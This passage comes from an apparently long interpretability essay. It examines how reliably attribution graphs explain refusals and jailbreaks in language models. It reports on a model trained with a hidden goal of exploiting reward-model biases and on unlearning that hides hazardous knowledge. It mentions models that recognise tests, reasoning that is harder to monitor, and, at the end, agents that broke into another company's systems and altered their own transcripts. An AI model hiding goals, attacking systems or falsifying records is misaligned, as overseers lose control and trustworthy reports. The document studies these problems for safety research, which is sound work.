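Testing a mechanism on new prompts is laborious but possible. The claim that no other route leads to harm is harder to test, because it covers every prompt anyone could write.

If a researcher tests *n* randomly chosen prompts and none produces harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 such tests, that limit is 1%, or 10,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests. The limit doesn't apply to attackers, because they keep trying prompts until one works instead of choosing them at random.

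Each graph explains a run that has already happened, and it leaves out inactive features and the reasons the model attended to the tokens it did. If a model has a second way of producing a harmful answer, and neither prompt in the pair triggered it, both graphs will omit it. The backup features in Gemma show that this can happen with refusals, and there is no evidence that harmful compliance is simpler.

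Prompt-independent connection weights do not fully solve the problem. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these weights hard to understand, and the corrected weights can still hide suppression. All of them describe the transcoder, so even a complete account of them would not prove a claim about the original model.

### How often the graphs give an answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as existence proofs and say that the limits of their tools undoubtedly biased their selection of cases.

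A comparison needs two readable graphs, and a single prompt yields one 25% of the time. Both graphs would be readable in about 6% of pairs if the two outcomes were independent, and in 25% if they always succeeded or failed together. The rate for matched prompts is probably between these, but it may be lower for jailbreaks because unusual text tends to produce large transcoder errors. For example, error nodes hid the source of the refusal in the graph for the scrambled request for malicious code.

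Because the method can fail, it is also hard to interpret a feature's absence from a graph. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the rhyming poems they studied from Claude. In the rest, either Claude had not planned the rhyme or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word. Similarly, if the graph of a jailbreak has no harm feature, the model may not have represented the harm, or the transcoder may have had no feature for it.

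### Graphs that match the output but not the mechanism

A graph can also be readable and wrong. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how far the local replacement model responds to changes in the same way as the original. (This is different from the faithfulness of a circuit, the score F in the Qwen2.5 study.)

Training a transcoder to match the original model's outputs does not guarantee that its features respond to the same things the model does. Suppose that in the transcoder's training text, dangerous topics always come with requests for instructions. A transcoder feature could respond to the topic alone, while the original model responds to the request, and their outputs would still agree on all of that text. Their outputs would differ on a jailbreak prompt that contains only one of the two, but the error nodes would add back the difference, so the final output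 would still match.

Some interventions cannot detect this kind of failure because effects inside the layers they hold fixed agree with the graph by construction, as in the bleach and ammonia case. Lindsey and colleagues warn that, in later layers, an indirect effect shown in the graph may not exist in the original model. A chain from a harm feature through a harmful-request feature to "I" is one such indirect effect.

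In one of several tests, Ameisen and colleagues used the graph to predict how much one feature influenced another, then ablated the first feature in the original model and measured the change in the second. The predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, so the graph was a good but imperfect guide to which effects were large.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. With each further layer, the directions drifted gradually, while the sizes of the effects became very inaccurate. The size errors were worse with larger transcoders, even though a larger transcoder can reproduce the model's activity more accurately. The researchers suspect that the cause is freezing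 the model's scaling factors.

When comparing refusals, a claim that a path appears in one graph but not another is therefore more trustworthy than a claim that the path is twice as strong. Short paths are more trustworthy than long ones.

The choice of interventions also favours success, because researchers typically tried a range of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. That is reasonable when looking for a mechanism, but a random control then needs to be tried across the same layers and reported at its own best layer. Otherwise the comparison will be biased towards the chosen features.

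### Dependence on the dictionary and the test

A transcoder or sparse autoencoder learns a set of features called its dictionary. Che and Li cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that retraining a dictionary from a different random start can produce different features. The effect is especially strong for one type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active.

Two graphs made with the same dictionary differ because the model's two runs differ, but another dictionary may change how that difference is described. One dictionary might have a single feature for dangerous instructions, which disappears in the jailbreak. Another might split the same activity among a weapons feature, a recipe feature and an error node, all of which weaken without disappearing. A researcher could repeat the comparison with a second dictionary and keep only the conclusions that hold with both, though few research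 groups have two good dictionaries for the same model.

Measures of a circuit's quality have a similar weakness. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues' finding that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

An invented example shows why. Let the margin between refusing and complying be

```
margin = circuit + background − 4
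```

In a simple example, the margin is the circuit's contribution plus the background's, minus 4. On a harmful request, the circuit contributes 5 and the background 3, so the margin is 4. On a matched harmless request, the circuit contributes 1 and the background still contributes 3, so the margin is 0. If one researcher replaces everything outside the circuit with its value on the harmless request, the background stays at 3 and the margin at 4, so the circuit's faithfulness is 100%. If another sets everything outside the circuit to zero, the margin on the harmful request falls to 1. Setting the circuit to zero too would give a margin of −4, so faithfulness is (1 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 62.5%.

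This circuit would pass one test and fail the other at the 85% threshold used for the Qwen circuits. Neither researcher has made a mistake, because the first measured how well the circuit explains the difference between two requests, while the second measured how well it explains the whole margin. A comparison of graphs usually concerns the difference, so the first test suits it better, but that test's score doesn't show what would happen if the background changed.

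### What finding nothing is worth

Developers sometimes make a structured argument, called a safety case, that a system is safe enough to use. Lindsey and colleagues considered what their method could contribute to one and concluded that finding no problems would probably be "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed something.

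The size of the update depends on how often the search finds a problem that exists. Take a model with a 20% chance of having a dangerous mechanism, and a search that never raises a false alarm. If the search finds such mechanisms a quarter of the time and comes back empty, the chance falls only to

```
(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) = 16%
```

If it finds them 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. Nobody knows the detection rate for graph comparisons. The quarter of prompts that gave satisfying insight doesn't estimate that rate, because a readable graph can miss a danger. To measure it, researchers would have to run comparisons on models with planted failures, without knowing what had been planted.

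Finding a route to harmful compliance is stronger evidence than failing to find one. If a graph comparison reveals such a route and an intervention confirms it, the model has that problem, even if the method is unreliable in other cases.

This difference is also one reason to use graphs to generate hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues argue that once a researcher has a hypothesis, simpler tools such as probes can often test it, but that guessing the right hypothesis will become harder as models grow more capable. A graph can suggest something nobody thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues say many of their results surprised them, though they did not record their expectations in advance. When the method works, a practised reader can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and grasp the overall picture in an hour or two, though testing can take longer.

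The second disguised bomb request is a good example of this use. Some features were missing from its graph, which prompted a test showing that the disguise itself made Claude more likely to refuse. The evidence for this is Claude's behaviour, which anyone with access to the model could check without trusting the graph.

### A hidden goal and a second route

Anthropic had one team train a model with a planted goal, then had four other teams look for hidden mechanisms in it without telling them what was wrong. The model's goal was to please reward models, which score responses during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 biased behaviours the model had learned and had to explain its root cause.

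Lindsey and colleagues later made attribution graphs of this model. They already knew about the goal, so their study was an easier test than the blind audit. They trained a transcoder with 10 million features and found one that represented the biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts they wrote in chat format, but on only one of them without the format. The model's training had apparently linked the idea of these biases to its role as an assistant.

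They then traced three biased replies. In one, the model added an unrequested verse about the task to the end of a poem. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of this addition from about 48% to 12%. In another, the model listed law schools, then usually told the user either to call the emergency services about crimes (42% of samples) or to vote (56%). Suppression lowered these rates to 6% and 0%.

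In the third reply, the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. This time, the graph contained only a weak route from the bias features to that word. Stronger routes ran from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, and bypassed the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training had built in a direct habit of mentioning chocolate, alongside the general goal.

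Steering against the bias features still changed the answer, to "vegetables". Judging by the intervention alone, the hidden goal would have seemed to explain this reply as well as it explained the others. But removing a weak route can change the answer when the top scores are close. Suppose the direct routes add 3 to the score of "Chocolate", the bias route adds 1, and "vegetables" has a score of 3.5. Removing the bias route lowers "Chocolate" from 4 to 3, which changes the answer even though that route supplied only a quarter of the support for "Chocolate".

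The graph was useful here because it revealed something that the intervention had missed. But the result also suggests that removing one mechanism may not be enough to repair a model. On a recipe where chocolate had a larger lead, suppressing the hidden goal might change nothing.

Refusals could have the same structure. Developers train models directly on many examples of refusing, and a model might learn both direct links from certain words to "I can't" and a general response to harm. A jailbreak that avoids those words would then bypass the direct links but leave the general response in place. Direct training does not always have this effect, though. The model had also been trained to encourage voting, and that behaviour disappeared when the researchers suppressed the bias features.

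### Refusals that follow long reasoning

Most graphs in refusal studies show how a model produced a word near the start of its reply. Many newer models write out reasoning, sometimes at length, before they refuse or answer.

Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about a request, concludes that it should decline, and then declines. A graph of the first word of its answer would probably lead back to that conclusion and explain little else. The computation that produced the conclusion happened earlier, and each of the 2,000 tokens would need its own graph. The reasoning tokens are inputs in every later graph, so a path that reaches one of them stops there instead of continuing back to the user's request.

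Because the software picks tokens partly at random, a model may refuse a request in one run and answer it in another, which gives a matched pair with identical wording. The two runs have identical graphs until the software happens to pick different tokens. That difference is due to chance, and comparing the later graphs would show only what followed from it.

A better target for tracing would be the sentence that most changes the odds of refusal. A researcher could stop the reasoning after each sentence, let the model finish many times from that point, and record how often it refuses. If the refusal rate rises from 60% to 95% after one sentence, that sentence's words are worth tracing. This method extends the substitution check that Tan, Zhang and colleagues used on failures in ordinary tasks.

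The studies covered so far only hint at how such refusals form. Most relevantly, Kompella and Mahajan tentatively conclude that a refusal in Sarvam-30B builds up over many generated tokens. If they are right, no single graph would capture it.

Reading the model's written reasoning is not a full substitute, because it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude could not calculate the cosine, but wrote that it was 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to find a value that would give that product. When the researchers suggested other answers, the reasoning consistently arrived at those instead.

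A model could justify a refusal or a harmful answer by working backward from it, as Claude did from the suggested answer. The graph revealed Claude working backward within a single reasoning step, where the method works best, and the researchers had a clear guess about what they would find. The graph did not show why Claude attended to the suggested answer.

### Neurons as nodes

Using neurons instead of transcoder features would remove some of these problems. Arora and colleagues showed in January 2026 that circuit tracing could work this way, and later studies have tested how well people can understand the neurons.

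Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its experts on each run, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's activity from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.

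These results are encouraging for graph comparison, but they are averages over general text. Refusals make up very little of that text, so the weak activations could matter for refusals without changing the average much. A safety comparison also needs to distinguish harmful requests from similarly worded harmless ones, which is much harder than distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random passages.

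The clearest advantage of using neurons as graph nodes is that they are part of the model, so two research groups that trace the same model will have the same set of nodes. If each group trained its own dictionary instead, their nodes could differ.

Neurons also make it easier to compare a fine-tuned model with its base version, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and each neuron therefore has a counterpart in the original. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made this comparison in models with planted faults, including hidden triggers for bad behaviour. They report that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had learned in pretraining, and that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The same approach could compare how a model processes the same request before and after safety training, which would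 hold the prompt constant while the outcome changed.

Neurons also detected harmful text without extra training, generally better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained vectors.

One of Shone and Dunlap's results bears on the claim that no other route to harm exists. They examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such a model gives wrong answers on tests of that knowledge, and a graph of one of those answers might show no route to the hazardous facts, even though another prompt could still reach them.

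A graph that uses neurons as its nodes still explains only one output on one prompt, and it still needs a separate account of attention and of neurons that stayed inactive.

### From explaining models to investigating incidents

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has since changed its priorities. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly monitoring models for misbehaviour they do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

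Written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people want to know why.

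Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team member Neel Nanda gave the example of models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He said that attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless there, and that subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on another had worked instead.

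A matched pair can be compared without a graph by subtracting one run's activations from the other's. This takes very little compute, so it makes sense to try it first and to build graphs when we need to know which steps produced the difference. Subtraction can show, for instance, that the model represents harm more strongly in one run than in the other, but not that the difference began when the model failed to connect a topic to a request.

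Other methods now describe a model's internal state directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from that description. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A description of a state also does not show how the model reached that state or what the model did next.

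The changes in priorities reflect judgements about which work will be useful soonest, and do not show that graph comparisons are wrong. They are a reason against using graphs for routine monitoring, which needs a measurement that takes little compute to run on every reply. Graphs are better suited to investigating an incident, because the investigator has one event to explain, has time to study it, and can change parts of the context to see which of them mattered.

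Even then, the method needs the model and an accurate record of what it read and wrote. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either, which ruled out building a graph of anything the model had done.
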